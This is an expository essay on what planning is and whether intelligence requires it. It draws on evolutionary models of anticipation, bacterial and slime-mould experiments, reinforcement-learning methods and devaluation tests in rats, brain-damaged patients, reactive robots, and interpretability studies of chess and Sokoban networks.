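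They first considered a constant discount. At 0.95 per step, a reward of 0.7 that comes 100 steps later counts as only about 0.004, and the agent in effect looks about 20 steps ahead. They rejected this because, however far ahead an agent looks, some task requires looking further. Looking five moves ahead is enough for noughts and crosses but not for chess. They also considered a discount under which an agent looks ahead in proportion to its age, much as a thirty-year-old might plan for the next thirty years. They finally dropped discounting and capped the total reward in each environment at 1.

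With the cap, each environment has its own reward schedule. One may give all its reward at the start, and another may give none until step one million. Υ still slightly favours early rewards, because long delays usually take more bits to describe. Specifying a delay of n steps typically takes about log₂ n bits, so doubling the delay adds roughly one bit and halves the environment's weight. A discount of 0.95 reduces the value of delayed rewards far more steeply, since going from 100 steps to 200 cuts a reward's value by a factor of about 170. Υ is therefore far from a score of present performance, and Chen's complaint about short horizons has little force against it.

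A high score still doesn't show that an agent plans. Leike and Hutter, who do use a discount, point out that an agent can do well by memorising what AIXI would do for the first k steps. With a discount factor of 0.95 per step, everything after step 90 carries less than 1% of the total weight. A table of AIXI's first 90 actions, followed by any behaviour at all, would score within 0.01 of AIXI. Even with only two possible inputs per step, the table would need about 10²⁷ entries. This is a version of Block's look-up machine, and Legg and Hutter reply to Block that they "simply do not care" whether an agent succeeds through a clever algorithm or a gigantic table. Their position is consistent if intelligence is judged by behaviour alone, but it gives the table nearly full marks for foresight that was exercised when the table was compiled.

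### When preparing beats reacting

Natural selection also scores agents over long periods, by how many offspring they leave over their lives. Biologists have used models to work out when it favours preparing for change. In *Evolutionary tipping points in the capacity to adapt to environmental change*, Botero, Weissing and colleagues (2015) simulated populations of 5,000 organisms over 50,000 generations. Each organism lives for five time steps and does better the more closely its insulation matches the temperature. It receives a cue before each new temperature, and its genes determine whether it responds.

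The simulation varies how many generations one cycle of warm and cold takes and how closely the cue correlates with the coming temperature. On a scale where a perfectly insulated organism scores 1, the ability to respond lowers the score by 0.02, and each adjustment after early development lowers it by another 0.01.

The organisms evolved to follow the cue when it was perfect and to ignore it when it was useless, whether the temperature rose and fell regularly or changed at random. Botero and colleagues conclude that the pattern of change matters less than whether individuals can predict future conditions.

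With good cues and rapid change, the organisms kept adjusting throughout their lives. With slower change, they adjusted once, during development, because later corrections were no longer worth making. When cues were poor and the cycle lasted very many generations, individuals didn't adjust at all. Instead, mutation and selection slowly shifted the inherited level of insulation, a process biologists call adaptive tracking.

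Poor cues combined with rapid change led to bet-hedging. In the fastest cycles, every organism had medium insulation, which was never far from what the conditions required, though it seldom matched them exactly. When a cycle lasted about three generations, organisms with the same genes randomly developed either heavy or light insulation, so that some would suit whatever conditions came.

Bet-hedging makes sense because population growth multiplies across generations. Suppose each member of one lineage leaves four offspring in good years and none in bad years, while each member of another always leaves 1.5. If good and bad years are equally common, the first lineage has the higher average, but it dies out in the first bad year. *Drift in individual behavioral phenotype as a strategy for unpredictable worlds* describes bet-hedging as accepting a lower arithmetic mean in return for a higher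 geometric mean, the average suited to multiplication. Adding up points hides the risk of dying in a bad period. In the food-storing example, the feeder gets nothing for three periods in a row, which a real animal might not survive.

A lineage can even match its environment's statistics without any individual sensing anything. Suppose its members switch at random between a form suited to mild conditions and one suited to harsh conditions. In a simple mathematical model, the lineage grows fastest if its members switch at the same rate as conditions change. If mild spells last 100 generations on average, about one in 100 individuals with the mild-weather form should switch in each generation. A sensor would let every individual switch at the right moment, but maintaining it uses resources all the time, and it is useful only when conditions change. The longer each spell lasts, the less benefit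 a sensor provides relative to the resources it uses.

*Biological Prescience*, a review of anticipation in living things, adds another factor, the time an organism needs to respond. If growing a winter coat takes six weeks, an animal that waits for the first frost will be cold for six weeks. The review concludes that anticipation is most useful when responses are slow and uncertainty is high. A good forecast is more valuable when the weather is hard to guess without one, but following cues wastes effort if no available cue can predict the weather. The review's conclusion can therefore be consistent with the finding of Botero and colleagues that cues have to be reliable.

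Cues also go out of date. In the model from *The genetics of phenotypic plasticity. XII. Temporal and spatial heterogeneity*, selection works against responding to a cue during development if the environment then changes. Kronholm (2022), in *Evolution of anticipatory effects mediated by epigenetic changes*, extended the simulation of Botero and colleagues so that parents could prepare their offspring for conditions the parents had sensed, as some plants do after insects attack them. This ability evolved when cues were reliable, it reduced fitness only slightly, and conditions changed at an intermediate rate, but it was always less beneficial than individuals adjusting to cues they sensed themselves.

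Wrong or needless preparation can do harm outside simulations too. *Natural Variation in Preparation for Nutrient Depletion Reveals a Cost–Benefit Tradeoff* mentions that heat normally makes *E. coli* prepare for low oxygen as well, but that they lost this response in a laboratory where they were heated repeatedly and never ran short of oxygen.

These models are simplified, and other work has qualified them. In *The evolution of reversible plasticity in stable environments*, the ability to undo earlier adjustments evolves even though the environment never changes, because organisms that are still learning about it sometimes develop in the wrong direction. An experiment in *Evolution of thermal tolerance and phenotypic plasticity* exposed populations to slow, predictable temperature swings, for which theory predicted adaptive tracking. Half the populations adapted to the warm extreme and the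 rest to a milder temperature, which looked more like bet-hedging. The swings may have been too large for the populations to track.

None of the simulated organisms compares the outcomes of different actions, so the models are about anticipation in general. Still, a planner needs information about the future at least as much as an organism that follows cues, and probably needs more resources to use it. The benefit of anticipation can also disappear quickly. When Botero and colleagues lowered the correlation between cue and temperature from 0.3 to 0.2 in a rapidly changing environment, populations that had evolved to follow the cue collapsed, and most died out. Organisms that ignored the cue would have done better there, so a test that gave them lower scores for failing to prepare would have ranked them wrongly.

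## How does planning differ from other ways of preparing for the future?

The simulated organisms of Botero and colleagues prepared for change by following cues, and real microbes do much the same. The Weizmann Institute's 2009 press release *Bacteria can plan ahead* reported that gut bacteria prepare for a sugar before they reach it. The discovery was real, but the title is wrong if planning means comparing the predicted outcomes of several actions. To see more clearly what the bacteria lack, we can ask of each way of preparing what information the agent receives, what it stores, what it then does and when this goes wrong.

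### Links built by evolution

*E. coli* bacteria prepare for maltose when they encounter lactose. *Biological Prescience* points out that their lactose genes only react, because only lactose switches them on, whereas either sugar switches on their maltose genes. The cell inherits this link as part of the network that regulates its genes. In *Adaptive Environmental Conditioning* (Mitchell, 2009), the doctoral thesis behind the discovery, lactose raised the activity of the maltose genes by about 37% of the maximum, while maltose had no effect on the lactose genes. According to Mitchell's mathematical model, partial activation is better than full activation when the wait for maltose is long or the benefit is small compared with the energy spent.

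The link could have been a chemical accident, so Mitchell tested whether it helps the bacteria. They grew slightly better on maltose if they had been living on lactose beforehand. Reversing the order gave no advantage, and neither did replacing lactose with galactose or sucrose. Three lines of bacteria that had lived on lactose without maltose for 500 generations had largely lost the early response, although they could still digest maltose. *Adaptive prediction of environmental changes by microorganisms* (Mitchell, Romano and colleagues, 2009) concludes that natural selection favoured the link because it prepares the cell for maltose.

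However, a single cell can't drop the link. If maltose stops following lactose, the cell keeps preparing for it, and only its descendants can improve, through mutation and selection. New links may also be slow to appear. Mitchell tried for three months to evolve *E. coli* that would prepare for heat when it encountered maltose, but failed. In *Adaptive Prediction Emerges Over Short Evolutionary Time Scales*, though, yeast took only 50 to 150 generations to evolve a link between caffeine and a toxin that came after it.

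### Clocks and seasons

Some organisms can prepare without waiting for a cue each time. A circadian clock is an internal cycle of about 24 hours that continues without outside signals. Light and darkness can reset it, and temperature barely changes its speed (Jabbur and Johnson, 2025, *Could photoperiodic responses have evolved before the emergence of circadian clocks?*). In cyanobacteria, which live by photosynthesis, the clock consists of just three proteins. The cell stores its place in the cycle, and this is enough for it to build up its photosynthetic machinery just before dawn, as *Cyanobacterial Circadian Clock* describes.

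The same clock helps cyanobacteria prepare for winter. In *Bacteria can anticipate the seasons*, Jabbur, Bratton and Johnson kept cells at 30°C for eight days, with 8, 12 or 16 hours of light a day, and then put them on ice. Cells kept on 8-hour days survived two to three times as well as the others. When the researchers deleted the clock genes, day length made no difference to survival. A single short day had no effect, and the full response took at least four. By then the cells had been through about three generations, so the ones that were ready for the cold were descendants of those that had lived through the first short day.

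Day length is a good cue because the shortest day comes about one month before the coldest air and two months before the coldest water. But the cells cannot check whether cold is coming. In the experiment, they prepared for winter in a warm incubator, and the cold came only because the researchers supplied ice. Jabbur and Johnson suggest that early bacteria may have had a cruder timer that measured day length by how much energy the cell collected. A cell with such a timer could respond to a cloudy summer day as if it were a short one.

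Seasonal hoarding seems to work in a similar way. According to *Responses of coal tits (Periparus ater) to aversive food*, black-capped chickadees store more food as the days shorten, which is what Dan Gilbert guessed squirrels do. In a 2016 news item from Ruhr-Universität Bochum, the brain researcher Sen Cheng says a squirrel would hoard even if somebody had fed it every winter of its life, but Cheng does not cite an experiment. If the claim is true, the squirrel has the same weakness as the cyanobacteria, because its hoarding depends on the season and not on whether it will need the food.

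### Rhythms and cues learned within a lifetime

The slime mould *Physarum polycephalum* spends part of its life as one large mass of living matter that crawls about a centimetre an hour. In *Amoebae Anticipate Periodic Events*, Saigusa, Tero and colleagues (2008) let moulds crawl along a warm, damp lane and made the air cooler and drier for ten minutes, three times at regular intervals. The moulds slowed down each time. The researchers then kept the air warm and damp, but many of the moulds slowed again when the next dry spell would have come.

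With dry spells an hour apart, 60% of the moulds slowed on schedule at least once, but only 10% did so three times. The effect appeared at every interval the researchers tried, from 30 to 90 minutes. Such rhythms are rare in nature, so the moulds probably had not evolved a specific response to each of them.

Saigusa and colleagues explain the behaviour with a mathematical model in which many chemical cycles run inside the mould at different speeds. At first the cycles are out of step and their effects cancel out. Each dry spell shifts all of them, and those whose natural period matches the interval between dry spells end up in step. Together, these cycles slow the mould at regular times, so the mould stores the rhythm as synchrony between cycles. Small differences in speed then put the cycles out of step again, and the slowing fades. The model reproduces the behaviour well, but Saigusa and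 colleagues did not identify the chemicals involved.

A newer experiment used *Amoeba proteus*, which is smaller and has no rhythmic contractions. In *Anticipation of periodic events influences cell motility in amoeba proteus*, Mueller, Martin and colleagues (2026) gave 21 cells four flashes of blue light, separated by 60 to 100 seconds of darkness. When a fifth flash was due, the flow inside 19 of the cells slowed by more than 20%. Five cells had slowed as much in one stretch before the first flash, and eight had in another. That weakens the result, but 19 is still far more than eight, and the median speed also fell. When the sixth flash was due, only eight cells slowed by that much, and the group as a whole showed no effect.

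Other animals learn cues. Pavlov's dogs learned to associate a bell with food and began to salivate when they heard it. Unlike a single *E. coli* cell, an individual dog can both learn this association and lose it again if the food stops coming, but it still can't prepare without a familiar signal.

### Learning which actions pay

Pavlov's dogs got food whatever they did. When a reward depends on an agent's actions, the agent can learn which actions lead to it. Suppose a rat starts at a junction in a maze. A left turn leads along the west corridor to the west room, where there is food worth 10 points. A right turn leads along the east corridor to the east room, where the food is worth 4.

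In model-free learning, the rat stores a number for each choice, an estimate of the total reward that follows it. After each step it corrects the number:

new value = old value + α × (r + g × value of the next situation − old value)

Here r is the reward the rat has just received, and g is the discount for delay, as in the food-storing example. The learning rate, α, sets how much the rat changes its estimate each time. The part in brackets is the prediction error, the gap between what the rat got and what it had estimated. *A neural network model combining the successor representation and actor-critic methods* gives the rule in this standard form.

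Let α be 0.5, and let g be 1 so that delay doesn't matter. The rat's current value for turning left is 4. The rat turns left and finds no food in the corridor, so r is 0, but earlier visits have given the corridor a value of 10. The error is 0 + 10 − 4 = 6, and the new value for turning left is 4 + 0.5 × 6 = 7. After the next trip it is 8.5, and further trips bring it closer to 10. The rat comes to prefer the left turn because of food two steps away, although it has stored nothing about where the turn leads. An agent can therefore have a long horizon without planning.

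The method goes wrong when something changes further along. Suppose the west food spoils, and an experimenter lets the rat discover this by putting the rat directly into the west corridor several times. The corridor's value drops to about 0, but the value of turning left stays at 10 because the rule corrects only the choice the rat has just made. Back at the junction, the rat turns left and the value of that turn falls to 5. That is still more than the 4 for turning right, so the rat turns left again and the value falls to 2.5. It turns right only on the third trip. *Accounting for sensitivity of latent learning to behavioral statistics with successor representations* notes that model-free methods generally need a lot of experience and have to relearn when the workings of the environment change.

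### Searching through predicted outcomes

A model-based planner stores a world model, which in this maze records where each turn and corridor leads. It also stores what the food in each room is worth. At the junction, it follows each option forward in the model. Left leads through the west corridor to the west room, where the spoiled food is worth 0. Right leads to food worth 4, so the planner turns right on its first trip after the change.

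A 30% chance that the west food is still good would make the left turn worth 3, so turning right would still be better. The planner can also choose a route it has never taken from end to end, if it knows each part.

Planning has its own weaknesses. If the model is wrong, the planner can make a bad choice and not detect the error until it carries out the plan. The search also grows quickly with the number of steps. For example, a maze with three options at each of ten junctions has 3¹⁰ = 59,049 routes. A planner with limited time has to search only a few steps ahead or ignore most of the routes, whereas a model-free agent looks up the action with the highest stored value.

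### The successor representation

There is a method in between. An agent with a successor representation stores, for each situation or choice, which situations tend to follow and how often, usually with a discount for later visits. To find a value, it multiplies the expected visits to each place by the reward there and adds up the results:

V(s) = Σ M(s, s′) × R(s′)

M(s, s′) is the expected number of visits to situation s′ after starting from s, and R(s′) is the reward at s′. In the maze, the record for turning left contains a 1 for the west corridor, a 1 for the west room and a 0 for everywhere in the east, so turning left is worth 1 × 10 = 10. When the rat finds that the west food has spoiled, R for that room changes to 0, and the value of turning left immediately becomes 0. The rat goes right without any wasted trips or searching. *Reward Bases* describes this as "instantaneous reward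 revaluation".

A changed route is harder to adapt to. Suppose the food is good again, but the experimenter swaps the far ends of the corridors, so that the west corridor leads to the east room and the east corridor to the west room. The rat learns this by starting in each corridor. A planner updates two links in its model and turns right, towards the better food in the west room. An agent with a successor representation still predicts that turning left leads to the west room, so it turns left.

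It corrects that record with a model-free rule much like the one above, but with visits in place of rewards. *Mice identify subgoal locations through an action-driven mapping process* sets out such a rule. With a learning rate of 0.5, the first trip leaves the record halfway between the two rooms, and the value of turning left falls from 10 to 7. The next two trips lower it to 5.5 and then 4.75, and it continues to approach 4 without reaching it. The stored value of turning right is also 4 and just as out of date, so the rat will keep turning left unless it sometimes tries the other turn at random.

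*Predictive representations can link model-based reinforcement learning to model-free mechanisms* argues that choices that look planned may come from model-free learning applied to a successor representation. An experiment can separate these possibilities by changing either the rewards or the routes. In *Toward the Emergence of Intelligent Control*, people learned two sequences of three items, each ending in a different reward. They then saw only the later parts again, with either the rewards or the final items swapped, and chose between the two starting items. A person who relied entirely on a successor representation would change their preference after the rewards were swapped, but not after the final items were swapped.

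### The devaluation test

In 1981 the psychologists Christopher Adams and Anthony Dickinson published a way to test what rats have stored in memory. They trained rats to press a lever for food, made the food undesirable, and then checked whether the rats still pressed.

*Inhibition of vascular adhesion protein 1 protects dopamine neurons* gives a clear version of the design. Rats first learn to press a lever for sugar solution. On three later days, they drink the solution in plastic tubs, away from the lever. After drinking, half of them get an injection of lithium chloride, which makes them feel ill, and the rest get harmless salt water. Finally, all the rats get the lever back for ten minutes, but pressing it produces nothing.

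If the rats had fallen ill where they usually pressed instead of in the tubs, they might have pressed less because they disliked the place. If pressing had still produced sugar, a model-free rat could have learned from the unpleasant taste to value pressing less. Because the experiment avoided both problems, a rat that has stored only a value for pressing has had no reason to change it and should press as much as before, whereas a rat that has stored the fact that pressing brings sugar, and now dislikes sugar, should press less from the start.

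Adams and Dickinson's rats pressed less, but later experiments have found both reduced and unchanged pressing. In *Stimulus control of habits*, rats learned which of two levers to press when they detected a particular signal. After the illness they ate much less of the food, yet in the unrewarded test they pressed as much as healthy rats and still chose the correct lever. They pressed less only when the food was arriving again. We would expect this pattern from model-free learning.

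Training may influence which pattern appears, but the evidence isn't always strong. In *Ethanol Seeking by Long Evans Rats Is Not Always a Goal-Directed Behavior*, rats that had worked for plain sugar pressed less after the illness, as did rats that had earned a mixture of sugar and alcohol after a varying number of presses. Rats that had earned the mixture on a time-based schedule did not. However, when the researchers compared the groups directly, the differences were not statistically significant.

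A rat that stops pressing has used more than a stored value, but it hasn't necessarily searched through a world model, because a successor representation would also let it adjust at once. A rat that continues may still be able to plan in other circumstances. The test also concerns only whether the rat currently wants the food. Experiments with apes and birds try to test whether animals can prepare for a need they don't yet feel.

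### Does anticipation need a model?

Strictly speaking, an anticipatory system is one whose present changes depend on the future, which seems impossible if causes come before their effects. In *Anticipatory Systems*, drafted in 1979, the theoretical biologist Robert Rosen (2012) proposed that such a system contains a predictive model of itself or its environment and uses the predictions to control what it does now. The prediction exists before the behaviour it influences, so causes still come before their effects. Rosen thought that much, and perhaps most, biological behaviour works like this, down to the level of molecules, and that the model doesn't have to be a good one.

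This covers more than planning. A heating system could compute tomorrow's temperature and come on at five whenever it predicts frost. It would have a predictive model and act on it, but it would never compare heating with not heating. The psychologist Kenneth Craik had described something closer to planning in 1943, when he wrote that an organism with a small-scale model of reality in its head could "try out various alternatives" and conclude which was best.

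Stepp and Turvey (2009), in *On strong anticipation*, quote Craik but defend a different view. They follow Daniel Dubois, who called anticipation "weak" when it comes from a model and "strong" when it comes from the system's own lawful behaviour. Neither term refers to how well the anticipation works.

The main example is a baseball player running to catch a high ball. The player could in principle calculate where it will land, or could instead watch the ball's image and run so that it keeps rising at a constant speed. If the image speeds up, the ball will go overhead and the player should move back. If it slows down, the ball will fall short. A player who keeps correcting in this way gets to the ball in time without predicting where it will land.

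Stepp and Turvey also describe two linked lasers. The first feeds its own light back to itself after a delay d, and also shines into the second. If x is the state of the first laser and y the state of the second, their rates of change are:

x′(t) = −a × x(t) − b × sin x(t − d)

y′(t) = −a × y(t) − b × sin x(t)

The second laser responds now to x(t), which will affect the first laser only after the delay. Subtracting one equation from the other shows that the gap between y(t) and x(t + d) shrinks at rate a, whatever its initial size. The second laser therefore comes to do now what the first will do d later, even when the first behaves chaotically. Measurements on real lasers show the same lead.

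These examples show that anticipation doesn't always need a model that makes explicit predictions. Each method works because the follower can already detect something closely tied to what will happen next. The player can't use their method before the batter hits the ball, and it doesn't help them choose which of two balls in the air to chase.

Stepp and Turvey add that anticipation occurs even in organs and single cells, which they think makes it too common to depend on models. Riegler, in *The Role of Anticipation in Cognition*, makes a similar argument about animals that we wouldn't expect to have models of themselves. Rosen accepted that anticipation was this common, but concluded that models were too. They therefore disagree partly over what counts as a model. The wiring of *E. coli* carries information about the order of sugars in the gut, and Rosen could reasonably call that a model.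 But the cell can't use it to work out what would happen if it acted differently, so it isn't a world model in the planner's sense.

### Which of these mechanisms are planning?

Model-based search is clearly planning. Inherited links, clocks, synchronised rhythms and learned cues are not, because a signal or an internal state produces the response without any comparison of options. The same is true of a baseball player who keeps adjusting to the ball.

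Model-free learning is harder to exclude because the rat at the junction compares several actions, using numbers that are in effect forecasts of reward. But a forecast of 10 points doesn't specify what the rat will find or where, so the rat can't revise it when it learns that the food in the west room has spoiled. The rat isn't planning, because it compares actions by how much reward they have brought rather than by what will happen if it takes them.

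An agent with a successor representation plans, at least if it keeps a separate record for each action. It has several options, predicts where each one leads and chooses based on those predictions. This is still planning even though the predictions may be out of date. Many computer scientists would probably disagree, because the agent never searches. It also can't work out the results of a sequence of actions it has never tried, since its predictions assume that it will go on behaving as it usually does. Its planning is very limited, but in a devaluation test it would look the same as full planning.

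## Can people or machines be intelligent without planning?

A counterexample to the claim that intelligence requires planning would be an agent that most people call intelligent but that never chooses by comparing predicted outcomes. Candidates include patients with brain damage, robots with no internal model of their surroundings, and neural networks that play strong chess without searching ahead. In most of these cases, only one of these two conditions is fairly easy to establish, and the other is hard.

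### A man with a blank future

The patient K.C. suffered severe brain damage in a motorcycle accident in 1981, when he was about 30. He lost much of his hippocampus, a part of the brain needed to remember events, and could no longer recall anything that had happened to him. He kept his language, much of his general intellect and most of the facts he had known before. When the psychologist Endel Tulving asked what he would be doing tomorrow, K.C. paused for 15 seconds and said he didn't know. He described his state of mind as "blank" and compared it to swimming in the middle of a lake with nothing to hold on to.

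Craver, Kwan and colleagues (2014), in *Individuals with episodic amnesia are not stuck in time*, report evidence against some researchers' conclusion that people like K.C. live in a permanent present. K.C. defined the future as events that haven't happened yet and said that people can change it by doing different things. He put 10 of 15 events from his life in the right order, and four of the five he misplaced were events he didn't know about. On a questionnaire about attitudes to time, he scored in the first percentile for living for present pleasure, whereas we would expect someone living in a permanent present to take whatever was in front of him, like the stimulus-bound animals that Suddendorf and Corballis describe.

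K.C. also valued later rewards. In 2012 Donna Kwan and colleagues reported how he chose between a smaller sum of money soon and a larger sum later, with rewards of $100 or $2,000 and delays of up to ten years. He would wait if the later sum was big enough, but a reward lost value for him as the delay grew, at a rate well within the range of 18 healthy people. He didn't choose like someone stuck in the present, who should nearly always take the early money, or like someone with no sense of time, who should always take the larger sum. Three other amnesic patients also chose much as healthy people do.

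This result may not extend to waiting in real life. Patt (2023) gave people with hippocampal amnesia the classic task, in which the delays and the money are hypothetical, and a new task in which they actually waited for and received rewards. The hippocampus was involved in the second task but not the first.

Choosing between options on paper also demands less than most planning. The experimenter describes both options and their outcomes, so K.C. had only to compare them. The task didn't test whether he could have come up with the options and worked out their consequences himself, and Craver and colleagues acknowledge that researchers know little about how people with this kind of amnesia make decisions. K.C. is a good counterexample to the claim that intelligence requires imagining one's own future. But planning, as defined here, doesn't require that, and the tests don't show that he couldn't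 plan.

### High IQ and disorganised lives

K.C. chose sensibly once somebody had described the future to him. In 1985 Paul Eslinger and Antonio Damasio reported a patient with nearly the opposite problem. E.V.R., an accountant, lost part of both frontal lobes at the age of 35 in an operation to remove a brain tumour. Afterwards he had an IQ above 130, but he went bankrupt, lost several jobs and divorced twice. Deciding where to eat could take him hours, because he would go through each restaurant's seating plan, menu and atmosphere.

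E.V.R. had several options and expected something different from each, but he didn't make a choice based on those expectations. It is therefore odd to describe his failure as an absence of planning. When Jeffrey Saver and Damasio later gave him social problems to solve on paper, he thought of options and consequences about as well as healthy people do. He apparently had most of the abilities that planning requires but couldn't use them.

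In 1991, Tim Shallice and Paul Burgess described a different difficulty in three people with head injuries involving the front of the brain. All three scored well on tests of intelligence, language and perception. But they did badly when asked to run simple errands in a shopping street and, in a separate experiment, to do some of each of six open-ended tasks in 15 minutes, typically because they spent too long on one task and neglected the rest. Neither poor memory for the instructions nor lack of motivation explained this. Shallice and Burgess suggested that the patients formed intentions normally but failed to recall them later when nothing around them served as a reminder.

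These people may be intelligent without being able to plan, or IQ tests may miss part of intelligence. The tests require little planning, because the examiner presents one problem at a time, says when to start and decides when to move on. We therefore can't tell from a high score whether someone can organise an afternoon.

J. P. Das, whose definition of intelligence centres on planning, helped to develop the PASS theory, which divides intelligence into planning, attention, simultaneous processing (grasping how several things fit together) and successive processing (keeping things in order). Das and Jack Naglieri designed a test, the Cognitive Assessment System, that scores each of the four separately. On this theory, E.V.R. has lost part of his intelligence, and an ordinary IQ test failed to detect the loss. But if the four processes are separate, someone can be weak in planning and strong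 in the other three, and most people would probably call that person intelligent.

The theory's critics doubt that the test isolates planning. When John Kranzler and Timothy Keith reanalysed its scores in 1999, they could barely tell the planning and attention scores apart, and thought that both mostly measured speed. The planning tasks are also short pencil-and-paper exercises, such as joining numbers in order, which Shallice and Burgess's patients might pass.

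The Iowa Gambling Test, a card game that researchers often use with such patients, has a similar weakness. Players draw from several decks without knowing which ones pay best in the long run. According to *Comparing and Contrasting the Cognitive Effects of Hippocampal and Ventromedial Prefrontal Cortex*, a review of brain damage studies, people with damage to roughly the part of the frontal lobes that E.V.R. lost tend to prefer decks with big wins and big risks. People with hippocampal damage develop no preference, even when they can draw one card straight after another. The review suggests that the frontal patients react impulsively to recent rewards without reflecting on their overall strategy. But a player can find the good decks by model-free learning, keeping track of how much each deck has paid. Doing badly may therefore indicate trouble with learning, and doesn't show that a player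 can't plan.

The frontal patients are some evidence against the idea that planning is part of the meaning of "intelligence", since the researchers who described their disorganised lives also described them as intelligent. This evidence isn't conclusive, because none of the patients had clearly lost the ability to compare outcomes. The cases are better evidence that a high IQ is a poor sign of good everyday planning. They can't show whether good planning is a sign of intelligence, because there were only a handful of patients and researchers chose them for being unusual.

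### Robots without inner models

In the 1980s the roboticist Rodney Brooks built robots that didn't plan, and argued that most intelligent behaviour works the same way. AI researchers at the time generally had a robot build a detailed model of the room, use it to find a plan and then move. Brooks thought this was slow, fragile and mostly unnecessary. He controlled his robots with layers of simple circuits, each linking sensing to a particular activity, such as avoiding obstacles or wandering. The robots could sense the room whenever they needed information about it, so they didn't need to store a model of it.

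Kirsh (1991), in *Today the earwig, tomorrow man*, explains how such a design can look purposeful. One example is a robot that collects drink cans. The circuit that moves its hand takes over as soon as the robot stops and detects a streak of red. No part of the machine predicts that reaching out will produce a can. Each activity starts only when its own cue occurs, and a fixed order of priority determines which one runs when several cues occur together. An observer might well think the robot was choosing between goals.

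Kirsh thinks this approach can achieve a lot, and uses jigsaw puzzles to explain why. Finding the right piece can be visually difficult, but a correctly placed piece never spoils a later one, so the player doesn't have to think ahead. If five pieces all look right for a gap, the player can try one and see where it fails to fit.

Some tasks can't be guided by present cues alone. A person making tea for guests needs to work out how many cups to bring, how the plates will stack and whether the pile can be carried to the next room without falling, and can't learn any of this by looking at the first cup. Kirsh lists several other activities of this kind, including dealing with people, whose behaviour we have to predict, and taking precautions against distant dangers. The difficulty is greatest when the same cue could lead to two situations that call for opposite preparations, because no fixed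 response to the cue will be right for both.

However, Kirsh is defending the use of concepts in general, and planning is only one use of them. He accepts that a creature can also cope with the future by being "pre-tuned" to it, as the young squirrel is, by remembering what worked last time, or by taking advice. For example, a tea-maker who always brings six cups because six was right last week isn't planning. So the argument rules out Brooks's simplest machines for many tasks but leaves several alternatives to planning.

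Each robot coped with only a few situations, so the robots don't refute the practical claim that agents need planning to succeed across many. They do show that purposeful-looking behaviour is weak evidence of planning, even when it is fairly complicated. Brooks expected to reach human abilities by adding more layers. Kirsh replied that success with insect-like behaviour was not much evidence for that.

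### How many reactions would an agent need?

Another way to do without planning is to store a response for every situation in advance. Block's look-up machine does this for conversation, and in the 1980s several AI researchers proposed something similar for robots. Marcel Schoppers called such a table a universal plan, although an agent that uses one only looks up its next action and never compares outcomes. Ginsberg argued in *Universal Planning* (1989) that the tables would be impossibly large.

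Suppose a walker has three yes/no sensors, for a dark sky, wind and a nearby awning. There are 2³ = 8 possible situations. A table listing whether to open an umbrella in each situation has eight yes/no entries, so there are 2⁸ = 256 possible tables. With ten sensors, there are 1,024 situations and 2¹⁰²⁴ possible tables, a number with 309 digits.

An agent doesn't have to write out its table line by line, because an electronic circuit might produce the same answers more compactly. Ginsberg therefore counted circuits too. Suppose a circuit has g gates, each combining two signals into one, and n sensors. There are 16 kinds of gate, and every input can come from any gate or any sensor. For a single yes/no decision, this allows at most

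16^g × (g + n)^(2g + 1)

different circuits. With ten sensors and 62 gates, that is about 2¹⁰¹⁹, enough for less than 4% of the possible tables. So most tables for ten sensors need at least 63 gates. The same sum for more sensors gives:

| Yes/no sensors | Situations | Gates that most tables need, at minimum |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1,024 | 63 |
| 20 | 1,048,576 | about 31,000 |
| 30 | about 1.07 billion | about 20 million |

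Each extra sensor nearly doubles the minimum number of gates. A modern computer could easily handle thirty sensors, but a hundred would need about 7 × 10²⁷ gates, and a camera has millions of pixels.

The argument is weak because it concerns only "most" tables, and nearly all the tables in this count are random lists of yes and no, which would be useless to any agent. A useful table has patterns, such as opening the umbrella whenever it is raining and there is no awning, whatever the other 98 sensors detect. A small circuit can produce a table like that. Where no small circuit can produce the table, planning won't help, because a planning program also runs on gates. Ginsberg noticed this difficulty but answered only that people have an "intuitive sense" that they solve problems by working out what to do, and that computers might do the same. The count therefore shows that an agent needs some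 compact way of producing its responses, but not that it has to do so by planning.

Ginsberg gave the example of stacking nine lettered blocks to spell "fruitcake". There are 9! = 362,880 ways to order the blocks in one tower, and 4,596,553 ways to arrange them in any number of towers. David Chapman replied in *Penguins Can Make Cake* with a program called Blockhead, which solves the problem efficiently without being a conventional planner. However, block stacking is easy to reduce to general rules. Ginsberg also imagined a baby who keeps moving the first block while somebody is fetching the second. After this happens twice, a person might carry both blocks at once or lock the baby in the bathroom, and the best choice could depend on whose baby it is. It is much less obvious that anyone could write a compact set of reactions for this situation.

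Ginsberg did not deny that agents can store responses for every reasonably likely situation. He thought approximate tables were fine for walking or playing a video game, where speed matters. He suggested that the sign of cognition was being able to do better by thinking for longer, which somebody looking up answers in a table can't do.

### Strong chess without search

Neural networks have since proved very good at producing compact reactions. In 2024 Anian Ruoss and colleagues at Google DeepMind trained one on ten million chess games. Stockfish, a conventional chess program that searches many moves ahead, estimated the chance of winning for the moves in those games, and the network learned to predict these estimates. When playing, it evaluated each legal move once and chose the one with the highest predicted chance of winning. It reached a rating of 2895, grandmaster level, in fast online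 games against people.

Chess has more than 10⁴⁰ legal positions and the network had only 270 million adjustable numbers, so it can't have memorised them all. It seems to be the sort of compact circuit that Ginsberg doubted anyone would find. Like the rat with its stored values, it compares actions without any step in its program that predicts what will happen next.

But this is weak evidence against the practical claim. Stockfish searched ahead during training, and the network learned from the results. Like Deep Blue, the network can only play chess. And although the program contains no search, the network might still do something like one in the long series of calculations it carries out before each answer.

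In 2024, Erik Jenner and colleagues looked for look-ahead in a network from the chess program Leela Chess Zero. They used puzzles in which the best first move depends on a later one. A simple statistical model could identify the best move two turns ahead from the network's internal activity with 92% accuracy. To test whether the network used this information, they also altered the activity. Altering it for the square where the later move would land impaired the choice of the first move much more than altering it for other squares, so the network was apparently using a future move to choose the present one. This is look-ahead, but following one promising line of play is a more limited ability than comparing several.

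### A puzzle solver that learned to plan

In *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025) found stronger evidence of planning in a network that plays Sokoban. In this puzzle, a player pushes four boxes onto four targets in a small walled grid. The player can't pull boxes, so one careless move can trap a box in a corner and make the puzzle unsolvable.

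The network learned by trial and error over 250 million moves, and its designers gave it no world model or search procedure. Computer scientists therefore call such a network "model-free". The term refers to how the network was built and trained, so a model-free network may or may not have learned to predict the results of its actions.

Bush and colleagues first trained simple statistical models, called probes, to predict the direction from which the player would next step onto each square, if ever, and the direction in which the player would next push a box off it. Probes given the network's internal activity did far better than probes given only the board, so the network had already worked out much of this information. When the researchers drew the predictions as arrows, the arrows usually formed connected routes from boxes to targets.

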